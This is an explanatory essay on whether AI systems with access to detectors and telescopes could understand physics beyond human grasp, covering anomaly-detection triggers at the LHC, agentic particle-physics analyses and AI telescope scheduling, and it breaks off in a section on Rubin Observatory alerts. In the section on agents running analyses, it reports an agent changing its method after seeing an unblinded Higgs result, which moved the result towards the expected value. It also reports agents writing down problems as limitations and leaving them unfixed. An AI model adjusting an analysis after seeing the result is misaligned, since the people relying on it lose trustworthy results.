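# Whether AI systems with scientific instruments could understand the Universe beyond human grasp

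## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in most stages of physics research. They help decide which particle-collision data to keep, steady the mirrors of gravitational-wave observatories, search data for anything unusual and, in some laboratories, choose the next experiment. This raises a question in both physics and philosophy: could such systems come to understand the physical world in ways people cannot follow, and would this give them abilities people could neither foresee nor check?

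Suppose that an AI system with access to the world's detectors and telescopes produces a new theory of matter and gravity, and every measurement agrees with it. Physicists try to read the theory but can't understand it. Its concepts match nothing they learned, its derivations would take longer than a career to read, and every summary leaves out something essential. Has the system understood the Universe? Do people now know more physics, or can they only make better predictions?

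A theory like that would have to match two that physicists already have. The Standard Model covers the known elementary particles (quarks and leptons, which make up matter, and bosons, which carry forces) and how they interact. It leaves out gravity, which is covered by general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and the curvature steers matter and light. Physicists have no tested theory that joins the two. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues doubt that AI will produce a serious candidate if it improves only at prediction (*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, 2026).

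The theory in the example is imaginary, but milder versions of the problem already bother physicists. In *AI's black box problem*, a 2026 *Physics World* feature, Malone asks whether science is entering an era of discoveries without understanding, because AI systems now find relationships in data in ways that even their makers struggle to trace.

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started in July 2023 with the aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to Henshall (2023) in *What to Know About Elon Musk's New AI Company, xAI*. The company's statements differ on who is to do the understanding. SpaceXAI's *Careers* page describes its staff as a team "on a mission to understand the universe". According to SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, the company's AI should advance humanity's comprehension. A June job notice, SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), describes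 the mission in terms of AI systems that "accurately understand the universe" and help humanity in its pursuit of knowledge. An AI system could understand the universe without improving anyone else's understanding of it.

### Predicting, explaining and verifying

Predicting means stating the result of a measurement before seeing it. A model's predictive accuracy is how closely its outputs match measurements it has not been given, however it produces those outputs. Explaining means saying why a phenomenon occurs, and verifying means establishing that a claim is true or reliable. People often don't distinguish between the three because they occur together in the best-known physics.

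Accurate prediction does not require explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted very well but, by modern standards, explained very little. Shalyt and colleagues give the Metonic cycle as one example. Nineteen years is almost the same length as 235 lunar months, so the phases of the Moon return to the same dates every 19 years. Anyone can use this cycle to make a calendar without knowing what keeps the Moon in orbit.

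Shalyt and colleagues see recent AI moving back towards this kind of science. Their examples include GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which is a neural network. A neural network takes in numbers and passes them through layers of simple units, each of which combines them according to adjustable strengths, called weights, until the last layer produces an answer. Programmers don't choose the weights, often many millions of them, but train the network on examples, which adjusts the weights until the answers fit. Anyone with the file can read every weight but will learn next to nothing about why the network gives a particular answer, so people call it a black box. Models like GraphCast often beat conventional weather and fluid simulations, though they contain no explicit equations of fluid flow.

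Instrumentalists see a theory as a tool for making predictions and its explanations as decoration, so on their view the imagined AI theory would lack nothing if its forecasts were good. The physicist Deutsch disputes this with a thought experiment in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of a 1996 book. A visitor from another planet gives humanity an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains none of them. The oracle can predict from a spaceship's plans that the ship will explode on takeoff, but it can't provide the plans or the changes needed to fix them. Engineers would still have to work out how the ship functions, and they need explanations to do that. In Deutsch's view, the oracle replaces experiments but not the need for theories.

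Deutsch's argument works well against an oracle that relies on people for its questions, but it is weaker when a second program generates millions of them. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, describes how a German and American team, drawn partly from Caltech's LIGO Laboratory, searched a vast space of possible gravitational-wave detectors, using simulations to score each layout, and found dozens of new designs that are more sensitive than the planned next generation. The simulations acted as a limited oracle, and combining their predictions with search did much of the design work. People who understood interferometers still chose what could vary and what counted as better. Deutsch's argument therefore still holds, but it applies to fewer cases than it did in 1996.

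People can also verify a result without being able to explain it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares future AI theories with chess engines. Grandmasters cannot always say why an engine prefers a move, but they trust it because the engine wins. Some physicists would accept AI theories on similar grounds. Malone quotes two theorists, David Sutherland at Glasgow, who ranks reproducibility above interpretability, and Admir Greljo at Basel, who suggests that people could repeat an AI system's calculations and test its predictions. How far such checks can reach is a separate problem. Conversely, physicists work skilfully with several theories of quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed.

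### What counts as understanding

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science left understanding to psychologists because it sounds like a feeling. Writers on AI and physics now most often use the philosopher Henk de Regt's account of it. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of that account, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

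For de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists when its qualities suit their skills, so that they can use it. His test is whether they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps that a gas is a crowd of molecules, and that heat makes them move faster, can see without calculating that heating a sealed can of gas will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, raising the pressure. Passing this test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but de Regt does not require it, since other sciences may need other tests.

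This requirement matters because equations seldom give answers unaided. As Smidt notes, the Schrödinger equation describes all systems of electrons and nuclei in principle, yet physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen. For everything else they build simplified models and have to judge which details to drop. On de Regt's account, no fixed rule determines which ones, so the judgement takes a person who can see roughly what follows from the theory.

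Accurate prediction alone does not meet this standard. A perfect oracle gives its user the right number for every case but no sense of which features of the case mattered. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) class AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind network that predicts protein shapes, as an oracle that may help people towards understanding but does not directly provide it. They would judge a record-breaking battery material the same way if chemists could not apply the principles behind it elsewhere.

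Naming the right cause isn't enough for understanding either. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) imagine a student who answers "Why does global warming happen?" with "Because of the greenhouse effect". The answer is correct, but the student may have no idea how the greenhouse effect warms anything. Such a student can't apply the knowledge or see what follows in a particular case.

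If understanding is an ability, examiners can test for it. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose questions of increasing difficulty. These start with what-questions about facts, such as the charge of the electron, followed by why-questions, which require an explanation, and what-if questions about how things would have gone under different circumstances. The score is a matter of degree and does not depend on whether a brain or a computer produced the answers. Physical understanding, in this sense, is knowing why a phenomenon occurs well enough to explain it and to say what would happen in new conditions.

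A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to the account. A just-so story, made up to suit the facts, can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations, and the review finds it hard to see why such a story should count as understanding. This objection matters for AI systems that write fluent explanations on request.

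If intelligibility depends on the user's skills, a theory might be intelligible to an AI system and to no human being. Krenn and colleagues think this cannot last, because a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it to a person, however far it lies beyond what experts now know. If they are right, the system in the opening example either can teach its theory or has not understood it. But their argument does not show that understanding always brings the ability to teach. They offer successful teaching as a *sufficient* sign of understanding, and state the converse only as a belief. Their other sufficient sign, using a theory's characteristic consequences in a new context without exact computation, does not involve teaching.

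Deutsch's oracle would answer every what-if question about an experiment perfectly, and experiments could confirm its answers. Of Barman and colleagues' questions, only the why-questions would distinguish the oracle from a system that understands. The difficulty is that an examiner has to be able to follow an answer to a why-question in order to mark it.

### Beyond grasp in practice and in principle

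A theory that no physicist can follow may be beyond human grasp in practice or in principle. It is beyond grasp in practice if it is too long, too complex or too slow for any person to follow with the time and tools available. For example, a competent programmer can follow any page of a modern car's software, but nobody could read all of it and hold it in mind. A theory is beyond grasp in principle if a human mind could not understand it whatever time, teaching and tools it had. Dogs have limits of this kind. A dog can learn when its owner's train arrives, but no trainer could teach it why the train does not run on public holidays. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's makeup prevents it from forming the concepts needed to understand a truth. Whether human minds are closed in this way to any part of physics is disputed.

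A physicist who has spent ten years on the AI system's theory without progress can't tell whether it is beyond human grasp or just needs more time. Failure now is also weak evidence of failure later, because skills change. Erwin Schrödinger complained in the 1920s that nobody could picture Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, but students now learn it routinely. De Haro and de Regt conclude that picturing a theory often helps people understand it but isn't required, and they argue that even theories without space and time at the basic level can be intelligible.

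Writers on AI often don't say which sense they mean. Jeannot fears theories that predict with extraordinary accuracy and "that no human mind can truly comprehend", yet the chess engine, whose reasoning is spread over millions of parameters, looks more like a case of there being too much to follow. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility of discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that AI systems could communicate to one another but not to people, who might then have trouble recognising that a significant discovery had happened.

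### Four grades of instrument access

Instrument access partly determines what an AI system could find out. This access has four grades: the ability to read, select, schedule or steer what an instrument measures.

The lowest level of access is reading an archive. Malone reports that in 2024 the team behind ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, published a search of recorded collisions. The search used an algorithm that had learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged the rest. It found no significant departure from the Standard Model. A system with this access works with what other people chose to measure and keep.

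A system that selects data as they arrive helps determine what data will be available to study. The LHC's detectors register up to thirty million collisions a second, too many to store, so electronics and software called a trigger select which ones to keep within microseconds and discard most of them. Its hardware stage passes about one in four thousand, according to Smidt, and some of the machine-learning models inside it produce a result in under fifty nanoseconds. Except for a small random sample kept as a safeguard, the collisions the trigger rejects are permanently lost.

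In scheduling or steering, the system acts on the instrument itself. It may choose which patch of sky a telescope observes next, or adjust an X-ray beam during an experiment. Smidt describes how machine learning helps control the mirrors at LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time predicted by general relativity. The waves change the distances between the mirrors by about a thousandth of the width of a proton, so a slight tremor can mask the signal.

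In a closed loop, an AI system chooses an experiment, sees the result and chooses the next one. Malone describes such a loop at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where AI proposes electronic materials, robotic laboratories make and test them, and the results guide the next round. A system that only reads archived data can notice that two quantities rise together, but one that runs experiments can also hold one quantity fixed and change the other. Deutsch calls the physical world an oracle that gives the result of any experiment to whoever can set it up. A closed loop lets an AI system obtain such results for experiments it chooses, but only those its apparatus can perform, and no apparatus can rerun the history of the Universe.

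The system inside the loop may be a narrow program tuned to one task, or it may be an AI agent. An agent combines a language model, which is a large neural network trained on text, with software that lets it plan, write and run code, use tools and carry on over many steps. Jeannot gives an example from mathematics. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration to solve a problem that had occupied him for several weeks. In a closed loop, a single agent of this kind picks the hypothesis, designs the test and interprets the result. It can move much faster than a human team, but an early error can carry through everything it does afterwards.

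## AI systems in particle detectors

AI systems at the LHC help select which collisions to store and analyze the stored data. Selection matters more, because data the trigger (the real-time selection system) rejects can't be recovered.

### From forty million crossings to a thousand

The LHC's two proton beams travel in bunches, which can cross inside a detector every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some places in the beams are empty, so the bunches actually collide 30 million times a second. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (SMARTHEP Network, 2025) puts the resulting flow of data at a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, every second. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) describes how experiments now filter such flows close to the sensors.

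CMS, one of the LHC's two general-purpose detectors along with ATLAS, selects which crossings to keep in two steps. First, custom electronics called the level-1 trigger process each crossing within 3.8 microseconds. They pass about 100,000 crossings a second out of 40 million, or one in 400, as Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*. (Smidt's figure of one in four thousand is too low by a factor of ten.) A farm of ordinary processors then examines those crossings in more detail and stores about 1,000 a second, which leaves roughly one crossing in 40,000 for physicists to study later.

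For most of the LHC's history, people wrote the rules for what to keep. Gerlach and colleagues describe the trade-off this involves. A trigger designed for one process selects it efficiently but is no use for anything else. A general trigger might keep every crossing with a very energetic jet, a narrow spray of particles from a quark or gluon. It covers more possibilities, but physicists have to set its energy threshold high to limit the rate, so it misses new particles that release little energy. The LHC could have been making such particles for years with almost no trace of them in the stored data.

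### Scoring a crossing by how unusual it is

CMS has added two algorithms to its level-1 trigger that look for unusual crossings instead of specified ones. Both are autoencoders, neural networks with an encoder that compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from them. CMS trains them on "zero bias" data, which a random trigger records regardless of content. The networks learn to compress and rebuild common collisions well, but they do worse on anything that was rare or absent in training.

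AXOL1TL, the first of these algorithms, works on particles that the trigger has already roughly identified. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) lists its inputs: up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons, and the missing energy that hints at particles escaping unseen. AXOL1TL is a *variational* autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean, μ, and a spread for each compressed number. Training pulls the means towards zero. Common collisions dominate the training data and end up close to zero, while odd ones tend to land further out. In the 2024 version, the anomaly score was simply the squared distance from zero over eight means:

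score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

This formula doesn't need the decoder, which saves time and circuitry. The trigger runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023), a single algorithm may get as little as 50 nanoseconds and a few percent of a chip.

In 2025 CMS changed the definition. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL adds a network that extracts features from the data, and scores each crossing by its squared reconstruction error:

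score = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here the xᵢ are the autoencoder's inputs and the x′ᵢ are its reconstructions of them. For most of the simulated new particles that CMS used as a test, the new version caught more than the old one at the same total rate. The training uses no theory of new physics, but the choice between versions drew on particles that theorists had already imagined.

CICADA works earlier, before the trigger has identified any particles. It takes a grid of 18 by 14 energy readings from the calorimeter, the part of the detector that absorbs particles and measures their energy. An autoencoder rebuilds the grid, and the score is the average squared difference between the 252 original readings and the rebuilt ones. The full autoencoder has about 300,000 adjustable parameters, too many for the trigger's chips. CMS therefore trains a "student" network of about 10,000 parameters to predict the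 autoencoder's score directly from the grid in under 200 nanoseconds.

Ordinary data contain very few high-scoring events, so the student's trainers add events that they know will score high. In their experiments, Gerlach and colleagues added collisions that produced pairs of top quarks. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, writes that no signal hypothesis enters the two algorithms at any stage. That is true of CICADA's teacher, but people choose some of the unusual examples used to train the student.

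CMS tested AXOL1TL cautiously because an error in the trigger can stop the detector from recording. Data missed during such a pause cannot be recovered, according to *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023). During 2023 the algorithm therefore ran on a copy of the trigger hardware. *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) explains that the copy received the same inputs but could not cause CMS to record anything.

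The two algorithms ran throughout the 2024 data taking and selected more than four billion events for permanent storage. The events that no other trigger would have kept took up less than one percent of the level-1 rate. Vami describes a first check on AXOL1TL's share of these events, in which physicists took events with two muons and calculated the mass of whatever had produced each pair. Clear peaks appeared at the masses of known particles, including the J/ψ and the Z boson. The enrichment was stronger for the Z, which is rarer and more energetic.

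Vami takes this as evidence that the algorithm tends to select events a physicist would find interesting. It also shows a limitation, since the algorithm gives high scores to rare or energetic events, and most rare events at the LHC are known physics. If a new particle's decays looked like ordinary collisions, they would get a low score, and the trigger would discard those collisions as before.

ATLAS has its own version, GELATO, which uses one anomaly detector in the hardware trigger and a second, simpler one in the software stage. Giacalone gives its current rates as one event a second at the first stage and one every ten seconds at the second. The targets are 500 and 10 events a second, so GELATO has so far added very little to what ATLAS stores.

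### Searching stored data without a theory

Once collisions are stored, physicists have time to use subtler methods. To look for a new particle with machine learning, they usually simulate what the particle would do and train a classifier, a network that sorts events into types, on labelled examples of signal and background. This works well, but each search needs a theory, and nobody can run a search for every possible theory.

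Classification without labels avoids the need for simulated signals. Suppose an unknown heavy particle decays into two jets. Physicists calculate the combined mass of the two jets in every event. For ordinary collisions, the number of events falls smoothly as this mass rises, but the new particle would add a cluster of events near its own mass. Physicists pick a window of masses and train a classifier to tell events inside the window from events on either side, using only the internal structure of the jets. If the window contains nothing new, the two groups look alike and the classifier learns only noise. But enough decays of the new particle in the window would be the one real difference between the groups, so the classifier would learn to recognise them without labelled examples.

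The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states*, sets out why this works. Let x stand for the measured properties of an event, and let f be the unknown fraction of events that come from the new particle. A perfect classifier would learn the ratio

R(x) = p_data(x) / p_background(x) = (1 − f) + f · p_signal(x) / p_background(x)

where each p is the probability of finding those properties in that kind of event. Whatever the value of f, as long as it isn't zero, R rises and falls with the ratio of signal to background. Sorting events by R therefore puts them in the same order as the best possible classifier for that particular signal would.

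The classifier needs enough signal to learn from. It also must not be able to infer the mass from the jets' other properties, because it would then select too many background events in the window and create a false bump. CMS physicists reweighted the events to prevent this.

*Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) applied these ideas to collisions from 2016 to 2018. The data amounted to 138 inverse femtobarns, which means that a process with a cross-section of one femtobarn would occur about 138 times in it. The search covered particles with masses between 1.8 and 6 teraelectronvolts (TeV), roughly 2,000 to 6,000 times the mass of a proton, that decay into two lighter particles, each of which produces a jet.

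CMS used five methods because nobody knew which would suit an unknown signal. CWoLa Hunting, Tag N' Train and CATHODE are forms of classification without labels that differ mainly in how they build the background sample. VAE-QR is an autoencoder that takes the momenta of up to 100 particles in each jet as input. It tended to flag very heavy pairs of jets as anomalous just because they are rare, so physicists added a second network that adjusts the threshold to keep the same share of events at every mass. The fifth method, QUAK, uses simulations of several hypothetical particles as a loose guide to what a real anomaly might look like, partly to filter out oddities caused by detector or software faults.

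None of the five methods found a new particle. The largest excess, from a variant of CATHODE, was 2.9 standard deviations at a mass of 2.3 TeV. At any one mass, chance alone would produce an excess that large about twice in a thousand tries. CMS searched the whole mass range in steps of 0.1 TeV with several methods, so one such excess is unremarkable. Physicists require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Tag N' Train and CWoLa Hunting produced no excess above 1.5 standard deviations.

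The search also measured how much signal and background anomaly detection removes. Removing a larger share of the background than of the signal can make an excess more significant. If a selection keeps a fraction s of the signal and b of the background, the significance is multiplied by s/√b. In one simulated test, CATHODE kept half the signal and one percent of the background, which raises an excess of one standard deviation to five. VAE-QR kept only 12 percent of the same signal, so it gave almost no gain.

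An inclusive search looks for a bump without examining the jets' structure. Anomaly detection improved on this most for a hypothetical particle that decays into four top quarks, and could have discovered it at a production rate 6.4 times lower. But the methods did worse than the inclusive search when only one of the two jets was unusual. For one such model at 3 TeV, even the best method would have set limits two to three times weaker than the inclusive search.

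A search designed for a specific signal is still more sensitive to that signal than anomaly detection. Vami describes the sensitivity lost by searching more generally as modest, but the CMS Collaboration's 2025 comparison suggests that it can be large. CMS physicists trained ordinary classifiers on labelled examples of each hypothetical signal, using the same inputs as the anomaly detectors. The classifiers' gain in significance was two to eight times the anomaly detectors' improvement in the limits, depending on the method. However, only one of the models in the search had ever had a dedicated search in this mass range. For the others, the realistic alternative was an inclusive search or no search.

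People's choices also shaped the search in less obvious ways. In the first search of this kind at the LHC, ATLAS gave its classifier only the masses of the two jets. When CMS tried a similar version on its two test signals, the result stayed below three standard deviations. But adding a measure of how likely a jet is to contain a bottom quark helped CATHODE only with signals that produce bottom quarks and hurt it with the rest, because an uninformative input makes the real difference harder to learn. Physicists chose another of CATHODE's inputs because it worked for a wide range of the signals they had simulated.

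VAE-QR, which starts from particle momenta, depends least on such choices. It set the strongest limits on the particle that decays into four top quarks but was weak on simpler signals. So giving the network rawer data made the search less dependent on human ideas but less sensitive to some possible signals.

These methods can search for particles that theorists haven't described, but only within a family of events that people defined. The particle must be heavy, have a narrow range of mass, and decay into two jets, and the selected events must form a bump in the mass distribution. The LHC has found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, with or without machine learning. There may be none to find at these energies, so this isn't strong evidence against the methods.

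### Finding the top quark again

Because a search that finds nothing can't show that its method would have detected a signal, CMS physicists tested classification without labels on a particle they knew was in the data, the top quark. A top quark usually decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often decays into two more quarks, so a fast-moving top quark can produce a single jet with three cores, or prongs. Only about one percent of the events in the relevant mass range of the sample contained top quarks.

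Top quarks usually come in pairs, so if one jet in an event contains a top quark, the other probably does too. In ordinary background events, the structures of the two jets are largely unrelated. The physicists randomly labeled one jet in each event as the first and the other as the second. They trained a classifier to tell, from the second jet alone, whether the first jet's mass fell inside a chosen window. Then they kept the 0.1 percent of events whose second jets scored highest and looked at the masses of the first jets.

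A clear top-quark signal emerged with windows of 105–220 and 145–250 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, thousandths of a TeV), at a rough significance of more than ten standard deviations. The best classifier improved the significance only about 15 percent less than one trained on labelled simulations. The classifier learned nothing useful with a window of 65–150 GeV, which poorly matches the top quark's mass of about 173 GeV. A real search would have to try many windows, and each extra one raises the chance of a false alarm.

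To learn what the classifier had found, the physicists then shuffled each input in turn among the events and measured how much the scores changed. The inputs that mattered most were the jet's mass, the measure of bottom-quark content and a measure of whether the jet has three prongs rather than two. The physicists compared the most anomalous jets with the rest on these three inputs and inferred a particle of about 173 GeV that contains a bottom quark and has three prongs, which fits a top quark fairly well.

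Vami sees this as the chain of reasoning that a real discovery would need, and it shows that an anomaly detector can help identify what was odd about an event as well as flag it. But the description was easy to read because it used quantities that physicists had invented to describe jets. The classifier had seven such inputs, which CMS chose partly because they suit top quarks. For this step the physicists had also required signs of a bottom quark in the first jet, which raised the share of top-quark events to about 2.5 percent. The classifier could neither find nor describe a new particle that differed from the background only in ways that none of the seven inputs captures. Getting new concepts out of a network is harder than getting a ranking of old ones.

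### Agents that run a whole analysis

The trigger networks and classifiers are narrow programs inside analyses that people plan. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) handed most of the planning to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave the agents a short description of a measurement and the location of the data. The agents worked out how to select events, estimate backgrounds and uncertainties and fit the results, and then wrote the report. The data came from CMS and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000. An analysis, which can take a physicist years, took the agents roughly ten hours, including waits for usage limits, on a subscription of about $200 a month.

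One of the results was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first measurement of the primary Lund jet plane in electron–positron collisions. When a quark flies out of a collision, it emits gluons, which can emit more in turn. The primary Lund jet plane maps the original quark's own emissions by their angle and momentum relative to the quark. Using ALEPH data, the agents found an average of 4.75 such emissions, with an uncertainty of 0.22. The idea came from people, who specified in the prompt the quantity to measure, the algorithm for taking the jets apart and the coordinates to plot. They also told the agents that the measurement would be the first of its kind.

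The framework copies the safeguards of a large physics collaboration. Six types of reviewer agent check the work, and an arbiter agent rules on their objections. One reviewer sees only the original request and the work, so it judges the physics without knowing the framework's checklist. The analysis is also blind, meaning the agents develop their method without looking at the data that contain the answer. They then test it on a random ten percent of those data, and the program stops until a person approves using the rest.

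Reviewer agents caught a serious error in the Lund plane analysis. The first draft claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations of how quarks emit gluons. The reviewers traced the apparent conflict to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that rise and fall together, and the final version dropped the claim.

Other errors persisted later into the analyses. Of nine numbers that Moreno and colleagues could compare with published values, eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how the detector's efficiency changed with beam energy. In the CMS analysis, which measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau particles, a faulty test made every fit look almost perfect until the agent replaced it with the correct test, which the fit narrowly passed.

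The same Higgs analysis shows why blinding matters. On a scale where the Standard Model predicts 1, the first result from the full data was 0.34. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about one background with a measurement it had already made, and the result rose to 1.20. The new method is better, but the agent adopted it after the result was visible, and the change moved the result towards the expected value. Blinding is supposed to prevent this kind of adjustment. The uncertainty, 1.13, is too large for either number to reveal much about the Higgs boson. Single runs with two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, gave different values again, and the Claude Fable 5 value was below zero.

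Moreno and colleagues report that, across all the analyses, the agents often diagnosed a problem correctly and wrote it down as a limitation but didn't fix it. They also found that the agents were much better at following established strategies than at inventing new ones. In an earlier study they cite, however, agents working on a public anomaly-detection challenge chose sensible methods unprompted, combining bump hunts with classification without labels.

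In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) involved people much more closely. Their agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, wrote all the code for another ALEPH measurement, but a physicist had to approve each major step. In one check, the physicists found an excess of particles in one direction and traced it to a particular region of the detector, so the excess was a real feature of the data but not evidence about nature.

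People can read the agents' work, unlike an autoencoder's score, because it consists of code, plots and a report in the ordinary language of the field. But there is so much of it that checking it is difficult. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, list about thirty agent systems for particle physics and point out that physicists must independently verify each new piece of research code, often with no easy way to tell whether its answer is right. Comparison with a published value revealed the error in the Z boson's width. The Lund plane measurement has no published value to compare with, so Moreno and colleagues offer it as a candidate for other physicists to reproduce.

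## AI systems on telescopes, satellites and archives

Astronomers can't experiment on a galaxy, so what they learn depends on where they point their telescopes and how thoroughly they search the results. AI systems now do some of the pointing and searching. They also estimate the properties of the Universe using simulations, and forecast the weather from satellite readings. Such a system may find an object or produce a number, a forecast or an explanation, but only an explanation amounts to physical understanding.

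### Learning to schedule a telescope

A large telescope photographs one small patch of sky, or field, at a time, and each choice limits the next. Swinging to a distant field wastes dark time, while a field left for later may sink too low to observe. Computer scientists call this a sequential decision problem. The *state* is the current situation, including where the telescope points, how turbulent the air is, where the Moon is and which fields remain unfinished. An *action* is the next exposure, and the *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. The best schedule earns the most total reward over a whole night or survey, which may require passing up the exposure with the highest immediate reward.

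Observatories usually schedule observations using rules that experts write and adjust by hand. In *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to imitate old schedules from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped an eighth of the sky over six years with the 4-metre Blanco telescope in Chile. The survey's rule-based scheduling program had produced those schedules. At each step, the network scores up to 30,400 actions, each pairing one of 6,080 patches of sky with one of five colour filters. For each of about 64,000 examples from 553 nights, training raised the probability of the action the survey had taken. This method, called behaviour cloning, needs no reward.

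To judge the results, the researchers used a standard measure of how much an exposure is worth:

t_eff = η² × (0.9 / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, FWHM is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds, b is the brightness of the sky, and b_dark is the brightness of a dark reference sky. An exposure in standard good conditions scores 1. If turbulence doubles the blur to 1.8 arcseconds, the score drops to 0.25.

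The network pointed within five degrees of the old scheduler's choice 81 percent of the time when given single moments from nights outside its training data, and the average quality was the same. In simulations of whole nights, where each of its choices determined the next state, quality was on average 6.9 percent lower than the old scheduler's. The gap was negligible at the start of the night and reached about 13 percent towards the end. The network chose much closer targets in the single-moment test, moving the telescope by an average of 1.65 degrees per exposure, against 4.72 for the old scheduler. This may keep the telescope on one region of the sky as that region sets, so that it observes through more and more air. Early departures from the old schedules may thus lead to situations that the training data covered poorly, where the network strays further.

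On 24 June 2026 the network ran the real telescope for half a night. It scheduled 149 exposures in 5.2 hours, with an average score of 0.75, and a simulated replay of the same night gave the same average. The weather was unusually good for the season, so the test provides little evidence of how well the scheduler would handle passing clouds.

The scheduler delivered usable data but made no discoveries itself, and a system that imitates an existing strategy is unlikely to find a better one. Hur and colleagues plan to add reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. This could produce schedules no person would have thought of, but someone must first define the reward. The quality score above measures an image's sensitivity, regardless of what the image shows.

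### Language-model agents at a solar telescope

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that have controlled a working solar telescope at Ganyu, on China's east coast, since April 2026. One agent checks images for blurring from wind and stripes from cloud, another monitors the sky around the Sun, and another looks for active regions, the magnetically disturbed areas where flares occur. A central language model uses their reports to choose an instruction, which other software translates into commands for the telescope's seven subsystems. The telescope's older control program recognised only "clear" and "cloudy". The new system can, for example, switch to rapid imaging if an active region looks ready to flare while cloud is approaching, and arrange to pause when the cloud arrives.

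A language model can produce a confident and absurd command, so six layers of protection stand between it and the hardware:

- Instructions to the model restrict the form of its output.
- The agent platform rejects anything malformed.
- The older control program checks each command against physical constraints.
- Every subsystem checks its own permitted ranges.
- Electronic circuits limit voltage, current and timing.
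- Mechanical stops and thermal fuses act last.

If the network connection fails, the monitoring agents send plain data summaries, and a smaller local model is meant to take over the decisions. Nobody has yet measured how well it makes them. The next fallbacks are the old rule-based program and then a human observer.

These layers protect the telescope better than the science, because a command to observe the wrong part of the Sun with a permitted exposure time would pass all six. *A Multi-Level Validation and Traceability Framework for AI-Generated Telescope Scheduling Decisions* (Xiao and Wang, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It lists the ways language models fail as schedulers, including inventing targets and giving physically impossible positions. Its framework makes the model break its reasoning into small steps, each tied to a database field that a program can check. This establishes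 whether a decision is consistent and executable, but not whether it is the best use of the night.

Most of the evidence for the Ganyu system comes from replaying archived data rather than live decisions. On ten dates across four seasons, it detected every episode of cloud over the Sun without a false alarm. It also counted 102 active regions on ten dates, against 100 in the official American reports, but missed regions and false detections can cancel out in a total, and the counts matched exactly on only four of those dates. On those four, Tong and colleagues matched 12 regions by position and found an average offset of about 8 percent of the Sun's radius.

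The agents also keep memories of their past advice. A memory gains weight when the central model adopts the related advice and loses 15 percent of its weight when the model rejects it. This rewards persuasive advice as well as correct advice, and Tong and colleagues expect that the system will need to run much longer before the feedback measurably improves its advice. So far the agents have applied rules that experienced solar observers already knew. They find objects and decide what to photograph, while the explanations of flares still come from solar physicists.

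### Millions of alerts a night

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Its software subtracts an earlier image of the same patch of sky from each new image. Anything that has moved or changed in brightness remains, and the software issues an alert for each source within minutes, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026).

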